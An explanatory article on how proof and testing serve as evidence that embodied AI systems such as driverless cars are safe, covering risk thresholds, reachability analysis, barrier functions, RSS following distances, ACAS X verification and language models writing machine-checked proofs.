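# Proof and testing as evidence that embodied AI systems are safe, and why neither suffices at scale

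## What a safety claim about a machine in the world consists of

An embodied AI system is an AI model together with the physical machine it controls. The best-known example is the driverless car, in which the model takes input from cameras, radar and laser scanners and controls the steering and brakes. An automated insulin pump is a much smaller example. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes measures glucose every few minutes, and software decides how much insulin the pump delivers next. Household robots that clear tables and put away dishes are less mature than either. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of what robots can do, rates them as still too unreliable at the harder household tasks to be sold widely for that work.

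In each of these machines, a wrong output can become a collision, an overdose or a fire before anyone has reviewed it. Regulators and manufacturers therefore want evidence of safety in advance, which they can get from proof or testing. A proof shows mathematically that the system cannot fail in any situation that a stated model covers. Testing, whether on the road, in the clinic, in the laboratory or in simulation, counts failures in a sample of situations and uses them to estimate how often the system will fail in general. Engineers have relied on both for decades, but both have problems when an AI model controls the machine in a setting such as a city street or somebody's kitchen. These problems are easier to see once the safety claim is stated exactly.

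### The four parts of a claim

A safety claim precise enough to prove or test names a system, its operating conditions, a definition of failure and an acceptable failure rate. "This car is safe" is too vague to check. For the insulin pump, the claim might be that this pump, with this sensor and software version, worn at home by adults with type 1 diabetes, causes blood sugar so low that the wearer needs another person's help less than once in a stated number of years of use. Developers put a claim like this at the top of a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

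The system is more than the AI model. A new camera, a heavier gripper or a software update makes it a different system, and evidence about the old system applies to the new one only with further argument.

Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds, patients or tasks for which the maker intends the system. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain. They matter because danger varies greatly with the conditions, for human drivers as well. Germany in 2019 had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres on all its roads but 1.1 on its motorways, according to the official figures in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021). A driverless car that kept to motorways and killed three people per billion kilometres would have a lower death rate than the national average, but nearly three times the rate for motorways.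 For a household robot, the conditions are hard even to write down. Toyota Research Institute researchers pointed out in 2019 that no laboratory test can account for every object a robot will come across in a home.

A safety claim depends on its definition of failure, and definitions differ even for road deaths. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, publish different totals. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12. NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The Council also counts deaths up to a year after the crash, and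 deaths from crashes in places such as driveways and car parks. A manufacturer that counted deaths involving its vehicles by NHTSA's rule and compared them with the Council's total would look about nine percent safer than it was.

The acceptable rate is the part that engineering alone cannot supply.

### Every scenario, or the average over scenarios

A scenario x is one sequence of events the machine may meet, including what other people and machines do. For example, a cyclist swerves round a parked van while the car behind speeds up. Let X be the set of all scenarios that the operating conditions allow, and let f(x) be 1 if the machine fails in scenario x and 0 if it does not. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims about f.

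The stricter claim is

f(x) = 0 for every x in X,

or in words, every scenario is safe. A proof of it is a deterministic guarantee. (He and colleagues write "provable deterministic safety".) The weaker claim is

E[f(x)] < θ, with x distributed according to P,

where P describes how often each scenario really occurs, E stands for the expected value, or average, and θ is the acceptable rate. Because f takes only the values 0 and 1, its average is simply the probability of failure. This is the residual risk, and a proof, under stated assumptions, that it lies below θ is a probabilistic guarantee. In a more general version f can grade the harm, so that a broken leg weighs less than a death.

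Suppose a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in sharply on a wet road. If such cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in one of every 100 of them, the residual risk is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one crash per million trips. In a city where such cut-ins are ten times as common, the same car with the same software would crash once per 100,000 trips. Residual risk depends on both the machine and its surroundings, so a safety claim has to include the operating conditions.

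An average can also hide a predictable failure. Suppose a car never recognises a person lying in the road and always drives on, but meets such a person only once in ten million trips. Its residual risk from this defect is one in ten million. If θ is one in a million, the car passes, although anyone who knew of the defect could predict whom it would kill. The same car fails under the deterministic claim. Defenders of the probabilistic claim can answer that θ may be set lower, or set separately for pedestrians, and that human drivers have their own fixed blind spots, but somebody still has to choose how to set θ. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of how to represent risk in automated driving, notes that acceptance criteria come in several forms, including deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a general "positive balance of risk", so comparing them with the risk a system carries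 is not straightforward.

### What one failure does to each claim

To support the deterministic claim, an engineer needs a model of the machine and its surroundings, with limits on what can happen (how hard the car ahead can brake, how slippery the road can get), and a proof that the claim holds for everything within those limits. Successful tests can prove the claim only if there are few enough scenarios to test them all, but a single counterexample refutes it. The engineer can then repair the system, exclude the scenario from the operating conditions, or change what counts as failure, but each change creates a new claim to prove.

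When a system that was proved safe causes harm, the proof is often still valid. A proof may show that a car stops in time for any pedestrian it can see at 40 metres. If a child steps out from behind a van at ten metres and the car hits them, the theorem is still true. The error was in the model's assumption about how pedestrians appear, which checking the derivation would not have revealed.

The probabilistic claim needs scenarios sampled as they occur in the world, or a trustworthy model of how they occur, and a statistical rule that turns the number of failures into a bound on the failure rate. Without the bound, the result is an empirical evaluation, which only estimates that rate from tests. The bound always comes with a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound over many repetitions of the whole test.

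A commuter rides 30 trains and none is cancelled. If the line cancelled one train in ten, the chance of 30 good trips in a row would be 0.9³⁰, about 4 percent, so she can state with 96 percent confidence that the line cancels fewer than one in ten. In general, as He and colleagues state, after N independent samples without a failure, the failure rate is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. The 96 percent describes her method. If a hundred commuters tried it on a line that does cancel one train in ten, about four would have a perfect run and wrongly conclude that the line cancels fewer. The 96 percent is not the probability that this particular line is good, which also depends on what she knew about the line beforehand. The rule assumes that the trips are independent. If cancellations cluster, on strike days for instance, 30 trips in one quiet month are much weaker evidence than 30 spread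 over a year.

If one of the 30 trains had been cancelled, her claim could still be true, but her confidence in it would drop from 96 to 82 percent. She would have needed 48 trips with only one cancellation to be as confident as before. A single failure would have refuted the deterministic claim, but it only increases the number of trials needed to establish the probabilistic one.

### Why He and colleagues find both kinds of evidence wanting

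He and colleagues consider "scalable" systems, meaning those that work in many complicated places among people and usually need large AI models to do so. They find fault with all three of the usual approaches to showing that such systems are safe. Proof takes too much computation and leads to overly conservative results. Testing in simulation can underestimate the risk. Testing in the real world avoids that error but is too slow and costly, because failures are so rare that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to provide much evidence about deaths.

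Conservatism means treating safe situations as unsafe because the analysis cannot tell them apart. It arises from the way many proofs work. The engineer computes a reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from given starting states under the model's assumptions, and checks that none of them is a collision. For a neural network, the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the software computes a larger one that certainly contains it. If the model also lets every nearby driver brake or swerve at any moment, the places those drivers might occupy cover the whole road within a few seconds. The proof is then sound but of no practical use, because the only plan it can show to be safe is to stay parked.

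Simulation results can mislead because of the simulation gap, the difference between how the system and its surroundings behave in simulation and in reality. He and colleagues distinguish the gap in the system from the gap in its surroundings. The simulated car may brake better than the real one, and the simulated traffic may be less hazardous than real traffic. If nobody in the simulation ever runs across a road at night, the results will include no deaths of that kind, however many virtual miles the car covers. Running more simulations reduces the statistical error but does not narrow the simulation gap.

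Behind these complaints He and colleagues see two more general difficulties.

The curse of dimensionality, a term from the mathematician Richard Bellman, is the exponential growth in the number of scenarios as more variables are needed to describe them. If a scene is described by six quantities, such as the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the wetness of the road, and each can take ten values, there are a million combinations. With twenty quantities there are 10²⁰. A computer checking a million combinations every second would need about three million years to check them all, and a busy junction takes far more than twenty quantities to describe. The analysis must also include the AI model's millions of parameters, which makes the problem harder. Deep learning has considerably reduced the problem where the aim is good performance on typical cases. As examples, He and colleagues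 mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. This progress helps less with a safety proof, which must also cover atypical cases.

The curse of rarity is the lack of information about failures in data where failures almost never occur. Suppose a system fails once in ten million scenarios. A record of one million scenarios will contain no failures nine times out of ten, and a system ten times as dangerous would also have no recorded failures more than a third of the time. Engineers who want to train the system to avoid failures face the same shortage, because almost all their examples are of safe operation. They also can't easily build an alarm for dangerous moments. An alarm that caught 99 percent of failures and went off wrongly in only 1 percent of safe scenarios would be right about once in 100,000 alarms. Above all, such data lack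 corner cases, which are rare scenarios, often unusual combinations of ordinary conditions, in which the system may fail.

Rarity alone is manageable. He and colleagues give the example of an offshore platform, which seldom fails but is simple enough for engineers to calculate the rare event directly. A driverless car has both curses, which is why they want a new approach that uses proof for the scenarios where it is feasible and a statistical bound for the rest.

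Their case against proof is strongest in open surroundings. They grant that formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving things about software and machines, have worked for simple systems. For harder systems, their evidence is mostly the lack of a successful proof. As far as they know, nobody has been able to show that a driverless car won't crash in real traffic. This supports a judgement about present methods but doesn't show that no method could succeed. A proof can also be valuable without covering a whole city, if it covers the emergency brake. They acknowledge that the statistical half of their own proposal still lacks a general way to measure its errors. They also cite several earlier works that raise the idea of a proved bound on the probability of harm, but object that most of these treat it only briefly.

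### Acceptable rates and their units

Everything in the probabilistic claim hangs on θ. He and colleagues cite a value for each of three fields, and it is natural to set these beside the record of human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. (The figure of 1.09 that often appears in writing on driverless cars is the rate for 2013.)

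| System | Rate | What one counts | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | catastrophic failures | flight hour |
| Manipulation robots | 10⁻⁴ | failures | item handled |
| Driverless cars | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | crashes, according to He and colleagues; deaths, in the underlying survey | person in the population, per year |
| US human drivers, 2025 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | deaths | vehicle mile |

The differing units in the second column make American drivers seem far safer than a driverless car needs to be, and make robots that pick up objects seem very unreliable. A warehouse robot that handles 1,000 items an hour and fails on one in 10,000 will fail about once every ten hours. That hourly failure rate is a hundred million times the aircraft figure, but it may be acceptable if a failure means dropping a parcel with nobody standing underneath.

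At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, driving's 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 330 times the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹. But the two rates are for different events. A catastrophic failure in the air can kill everyone on board, and aviation practice applies the 10⁻⁹ figure to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so their combined risk is higher.

Converting the car threshold to a rate per mile requires a population and the number of miles it drives in a year. The United States has about 340 million people, so 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year would mean 170 road deaths a year. The actual number in 2025 was 36,640. Spread over the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drove, 170 deaths is about 0.005 per 100 million miles. The threshold that looked some 45 times looser than the human record is therefore about 215 times stricter. Its per-mile equivalent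 would change if people drove more or less, because the threshold limits deaths per inhabitant.

Even in a single unit, "the human rate" is an average over very unequal risks. According to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), 28 motorcyclists died per 100 million miles of travel in 2024, compared with 0.78 occupants of passenger cars. Rates also vary by state. Among states with enough traffic for a meaningful figure, NHTSA's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 range from 0.47 in Minnesota to 1.60 in Mississippi. When a company tests in one place and compares itself with the whole country, its choice of place therefore affects how safe its system looks, whether or not the company intends it.

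He and colleagues present 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a crash rate that half of respondents would accept. They take it from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. It was a convenience sample, so the answers do not represent China or even Tianjin. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents rated statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The frequencies of death ranged from one in a thousand to one in ten million. The share who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept" fell steadily as deaths became more frequent, and the researchers used a fitted curve to estimate the frequency that half would accept. For self-driving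 cars this was 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year. Most crashes kill nobody, so a fleet that met this number as a limit on all crashes would have to be much safer than one that met it as a limit on deaths.

A second study gives reason to doubt the number as an absolute limit. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in South Korea the same questions and compared their answers with the Chinese ones. Half of the Korean respondents accepted 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year from self-driving cars, more than four times the Chinese figure. In both countries, people also rejected the level of risk from existing traffic, so they evidently tolerate more risk in daily life than they will endorse on a questionnaire. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year from human drivers, and the actual rate in China was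 about 90 times that.

The ratio between the two kinds of car held up much better. Respondents in both China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Trust seems to explain part of the difference. Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving taxi had the same safety record as the average human driver. The students accepted the risk of the self-driving taxi less readily, and their lower trust in it explained this better than fear did. If trust does play a part, the ratio people demand could fall as they get used to the cars, or rise after a bad crash. Peng Liu, who was first author on both studies, had called the original results "not conclusive" in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*.

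The Tianjin researchers proposed two limits: self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable if they were about a hundred times as safe (Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*, 2018). But according to the German study of perception systems, even a hundredfold cut in road deaths would leave about 30 a year in Germany, compared with about four from lightning, a risk that people generally accept. The study also suggests reserving only a tenth to a half of the acceptable risk for perception errors, because other faults also cause deaths.

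In the United States, a fourfold to fivefold improvement on 2025 would mean between 7,300 and 9,200 deaths a year, while the threshold that He and colleagues quote would allow 170. Both figures come from the same few hundred people in Tianjin, but a developer would find it about fifty times harder to show that a car is safe enough under the stricter one.

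## Proving that a controller is safe in every modelled situation

A deterministic guarantee rules out all failures within its model, so there is no need to set an acceptable failure rate. Most such proofs concern the controller, the part of the software that uses the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, to determine what the brakes, motors or pump do next.

### The four steps

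A car driving towards a stationary lorry is about the simplest case. The engineer starts by writing equations of motion. If d is the distance to the lorry, v the car's speed and b how hard it brakes, then

d′ = −v and v′ = −b,

where the prime stands for the rate of change. She then puts bounds on whatever she cannot know exactly. Tyres and road surfaces vary, so she assumes only that full braking takes at least 8 metres per second off the car's speed every second (8 m/s²). Next she defines the unsafe states, here those with d ≤ 0. Last comes the proof that the car cannot reach any of them. Stopping from speed v takes at most v²/16 metres, so a car that brakes fully while it is still farther away than that never touches the lorry. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the distance is 25 metres.

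That one line covers every combination of speed and distance. The proof was easy because the car did only one thing. Real controllers switch between braking, accelerating and steering while the machine keeps moving. Engineers call this mixture of discrete decisions and continuous motion a hybrid system. The last step is the hard one for hybrid systems, and engineers mostly tackle it with reachable sets, barrier functions or theorem proving.

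### Reachable sets and the online verification of driving

Software computes a reachable set by working out, one short time step after another, everywhere the system could be. If another car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it will be between 11 and 16.5 metres farther on after one second, and between 14 and 58.5 metres after three. A planner that has to avoid that whole stretch of road becomes very conservative.

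One remedy is for the car to repeat the computation constantly on board, for the traffic actually around it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Their safety guarantee covers the uncertainties and behaviours in the model, as long as the space the car may occupy never overlaps the space other road users may occupy.

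Frequent checks over a short horizon don't show that a car will be safe after the horizon ends. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff address this by ensuring that the car always has a collision-free escape available. The car's ordinary planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The verification software computes every position those road users could legally reach, then finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still escape without a collision. It keeps the trajectory up to that moment and adds a fail-safe ending, such as stopping in a suitable place. The car may follow only combined trajectories that have been checked in this way.

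The proof is by induction. At the start the car is standing still, which is safe. In each planning cycle the software tries to verify a new combination. If it succeeds, the car drives the new combination. If it fails, the car continues with the old one, whose ending the software has already checked. So the car always has a safe ending available, however poor the ordinary planner is. Pek and Althoff tried the method in a BMW 7-series, in some runs with random steering and acceleration commands. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users.

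Pek and colleagues guarantee "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everybody else keeps to the traffic rules. The method can widen its predictions for a road user after detecting a violation, but it can't foresee the first one. It also relies on the sensors to detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. On conservatism, Althoff reports in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the Technical University of Munich, that the module did not reduce driving performance in simulations using recorded traffic. That is encouraging, but Althoff is one of the inventors, and recorded road users do not react to the car, whereas a human driver who sees a hesitant car may push in ahead of it.

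### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it possible to prove a system safe without following its trajectories. It is a function B of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in every state from which the system may start. If B can never fall below zero as the system runs, the system can never become unsafe.

For the car and the lorry, a suitable choice is B = d − v²/16, the distance that would be left over after full braking. Control engineers often require

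B′ ≥ −αB,

where α is a positive constant. While B is large, B may fall quickly, so the controller is free to do almost anything. As B nears zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing. It follows that B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative if B(0) is not.

For this car, the inequality requires a minimum deceleration: b ≥ 8(1 − αB/v). Let α be 0.5 per second and the speed 20 m/s. At 65 metres from the lorry, B is 40 metres and the car need not brake. At 50 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8 m/s². Engineers can put this rule between any controller and the brakes, where it changes only commands that would break the inequality.

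*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) works through a less obvious case. Two quantities, x₁ and x₂, change according to equations that include a cosine and a cube, and a control law pushes both back towards zero. The system starts somewhere within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The barrier is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. B is positive wherever the system may start, and negative in the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is about 1.8 from the origin. Some algebra shows that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, so whenever the system touches the circle, it moves back inside. This proves that the system never reaches the unsafe disc, without solving the equations of motion.

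Finding B is difficult, and there is no general method for it. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because a valid barrier may exist that nobody has thought of.

### Theorem proving and aircraft collision avoidance

In theorem proving, the engineer writes the system and the safety claim in a formal logic, and a program checks every step of the derivation. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, works with statements of the form

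P → [α] Q,

which read: if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run of α. Here α is a small program that can contain decisions, equations of motion and loops that repeat any number of times. To prove something about a loop, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves.

The best-known industrial use concerns ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores, optimised by computer to balance safety against needless alarms. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016)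 judged the table too large to verify directly, so they asked instead where the intruder would have to be for a given piece of advice to be safe.

Suppose a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. A pilot who does the minimum flies a parabola until the aircraft reaches the required rate of climb, then a straight line. An intruder that always stays clear below or to the side of that path is safe, because a pilot who does more than the minimum will be higher still. The theorem, checked in KeYmaera X, states that if every piece of advice respects these safe regions, no near mid-air collision occurs, however long the encounter lasts and however often the advice changes.

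The table was not built to respect the safe regions. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared the table's advice with those regions at all 648,591,384,375 of the table's grid points. Assuming that pilots took three seconds to respond, the paper found 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 percent, where ACAS X gave advice that could not be proved safe although provably safe advice existed. The other 97.7 percent include points where no advice could be proved safe.

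In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. Without intervention, the two would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 feet apart. ACAS X issued an instruction not to climb, so the pilot's aircraft levelled off and the intruder came down to its altitude just as they met. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began improving.

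The result depends on assuming that both aircraft fly straight, the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and ACAS X has exact measurements of every position and speed. Some counterexamples are false alarms, because advice is permanent in the 2015 model, whereas the real system would often correct it in time. The comparison is also weak evidence about states between the grid points, where ACAS X interpolates and can choose advice that is not the best at any neighbouring point.

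Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They model the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre in the least helpful way, and prove that the pilot still has a strategy that avoids a collision. They still have to limit how sharply the intruder can accelerate, because no strategy can rule out a collision with an intruder that is more agile than the pilot's own aircraft and flown badly enough.

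### A worked example: the safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules with proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its simplest rule is not to hit the car in front.

Imagine that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare the distances they cover. The smallest safe gap is

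d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the most that the rear car accelerates while responding, b_r is the least that it then brakes, and b_f is the most that the front car brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before it responds and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it then needs up to 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² or more, its maximum braking distance falls to 28.9 metres and the safe gap to about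 14 metres.

The rest of the proof is also by induction. While the gap is safe, the cars are not touching. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as described, and the formula ensures that it either regains a safe gap or stops before it hits anything. After stopping, it may set off again only when the gap is safe, and the same argument then applies.

Changing the assumptions changes both the safe gap and how much traffic a lane can carry. The last column of the table below shows how many five-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour at 20 m/s if each kept exactly the safe gap.

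| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 19 m | 3,000 |
| 8 m/s² | no limit (stops dead) | 39 m | 1,600 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit (stops dead) | 68 m | 1,000 |

The theorem holds in every row, but the events it covers differ. A car that follows at 14 metres has no guarantee against a front car with better brakes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car is five metres too close and can hit it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. At 68 metres the guarantee covers even a front car that runs into a wall, but the road carries barely a quarter of the traffic, and other drivers will keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no calculation can settle this choice and want regulators to set the values.

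RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, provided others behave within reasonable limits. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours drive into it. The only way to rule out such situations is to keep the car off the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the following-distance rule and of the matching rule for cars approaching each other head-on.

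Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees, because other people may not follow its common-sense rules. The objection is fair, but it also applies in part to their own method, which relies on other people obeying the law. Both methods require someone to decide which behaviour by others the car must handle safely and which would make a collision the other person's fault.

### Why exhaustive proof does not scale

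In the 1990s computer scientists proved that no program can correctly determine, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state. The problem is undecidable because a hybrid system can simulate a computer, with its continuous variables storing numbers and its switches carrying out instructions. One can build the system so that it becomes unsafe exactly when the simulated computer finishes its calculation. A program that decided safety for every hybrid system could then decide whether any given calculation ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

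This result rules out a universal method, but it is still possible to prove a particular system safe, as the work on ACAS X shows. Many restricted classes of system are also decidable. In practice, verification tools handle a restricted class, compute a set larger than the true reachable set, or sometimes give up without an answer.

Checking states one by one fails for a more practical reason, the curse of dimensionality. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10¹² cells for six variables and 10¹⁶ for eight. At a million cells per second, checking the six-variable grid takes about 12 days and the eight-variable grid more than 300 years. Two cars on a flat road, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading, need eight variables. A pedestrian with a position and a velocity adds four more, which multiplies the work by 100 million.

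The ACAS X comparison was possible because the table has only seven variables, most with far fewer than 100 values, and because the theorem had already reduced the check at each grid point to evaluating a formula. Without the safe regions, the computer would have had to examine infinitely many possible futures from each of the 649 billion points.

RSS avoids the explosion by considering other vehicles one at a time. Each neighbour puts a limit on how much the car may accelerate, and the car follows the strictest limit, so twenty neighbours take twenty calculations. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to allow it. They point out that if a car also had to speed up for someone approaching fast from behind, it could have to accelerate and brake at once. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation. Proofs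 scale best when engineers design the behaviour to be provably safe, which leaves them less freedom to make it smooth or quick.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The model behind the following-distance theorem contains only two points moving along a line, with fixed limits on braking. It leaves out black ice, detached trailers and camera errors such as classifying a white lorry as sky. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, using statistics, so their proof covers only the car's driving decisions when its sensing is correct.

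The definition of "safe" can also be wrong. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a driverless car waiting at a red light while an out-of-control truck approaches from behind. The car can escape by driving through the red light. Even if nobody is in the way, a specification that forbids running red lights requires the car to stay put and be crushed. An engineer who adds an exception for emergencies has to define an emergency and say how much danger to people on the crossing would be acceptable. O'Kelly and colleagues call correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions", and prefer to estimate the probability of a crash.

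In such cases, RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Most people would agree with this rule, but to apply it the car has to predict whether its evasive manoeuvre will cause another accident, which is much harder than calculating a following distance.

The same disagreement arises over pedestrians. Critics of RSS say that its assumptions about how pedestrians behave excuse the car in the very cases a careful driver prepares for, such as a child chasing a ball. Defenders answer that the rules do make the car slow down where its view is blocked, and that no driver can avoid hitting everyone who jumps out. Both points are right, and the dispute is about how fast the car should assume a child might run. A higher assumed speed would make the car drive very slowly past every row of parked vans.

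Those who favour proof reply more generally that every safety argument has assumptions, and a proof at least writes them down. A million miles without a crash also supports a claim about next year only if next year's roads resemble last year's, but the mileage doesn't show which resemblances matter. The RSS formula contains the response time, the car's own braking and acceleration, and the front car's braking, so an engineer knows what to measure. If the tyres slip, the car can lower its estimate of b_r and leave a longer gap. One option Jeannin and colleagues proposed for ACAS X is to check each piece of advice against the safe regions during flight and replace it if it fails. By contrast, He and colleagues see explicit assumptions about the surroundings as a weakness of these methods, and would rather represent the uncertainty with probability distributions learned from data. Those distributions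 also rest on assumptions, which are harder to identify.

The reply is convincing for things that change slowly, such as tyre wear, road surface or the health of a sensor. It is less convincing for the behaviour of other vehicles. By the time the rear car measures the front car braking at 10 m/s², it is already five metres too close. Engineers can also monitor only the assumptions they know they have made, and the formula leaves out events such as a mattress falling from a roof rack.

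### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs of this kind were also expensive because a specialist had to guide the theorem prover by hand, but language models can now do this work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X in five case studies, including a train with air brakes and the cooling of a nuclear power plant. The model proposed a proof, KeYmaera X checked it and showed where it failed, and the model summarised the lessons from that attempt before trying again. It proved all five within eight runs and a budget of $24. KeYmaera X's built-in automation had proved none, and one of the five had taken a human expert three days. When the model was given a plain list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two. Newer models are better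 at mathematics than GPT-5, so these results are probably a lower limit on what is now possible.

Barrier functions suit language models well because they are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. *BarrierBench* (2025) used language models to propose them for safety problems. *LLM2Cert*, by Cao and colleagues, then widened the task to 105 problems, some about safety and others about stability (whether a system settles down). A language model proposes a function and, where needed, a control law. A quick test on sample states rejects bad candidates. An SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or shows that none exists, then checks each condition the function must meet. Conditions the solver can't settle go to an AI agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

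In the example with the circle, solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth, that B rises everywhere on the circle, involves the cosine, and the one solver that could handle it ran out of time. The agent's first two Lean proofs failed on technicalities, and the third was correct. The system solved 81 of the 105 problems, compared with 63 when the language model had a single attempt without feedback. Solvers alone would not have been enough for 22 of those 81.

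Nobody has to trust the language model, because the agent can write only the proof, not the statement being proved, and a small, fixed part of Lean checks each step. Cao and colleagues also reject any proof that leaves a gap or adds an extra axiom. A failed proof attempt uses some computing time but cannot turn an unsafe design into a "proved" one. Proofs are also becoming easier to reuse. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides a public library of standard results. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows, with ACAS X as one example, how engineers can rewrite a model and carry its safety proof over instead of starting again.

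Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions true, as another of Kabra and colleagues' case studies shows. A forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above set minimums forever, but it can only add animals, and only at unpredictable times. The case study assumes that the populations follow the textbook predator-prey equations, which have an equilibrium, a pair of population sizes at which neither changes. If both populations start at or below the equilibrium, the department can top them up to exactly those numbers, and they will stay there. GPT-5 turned this argument into a correct 49-line proof.

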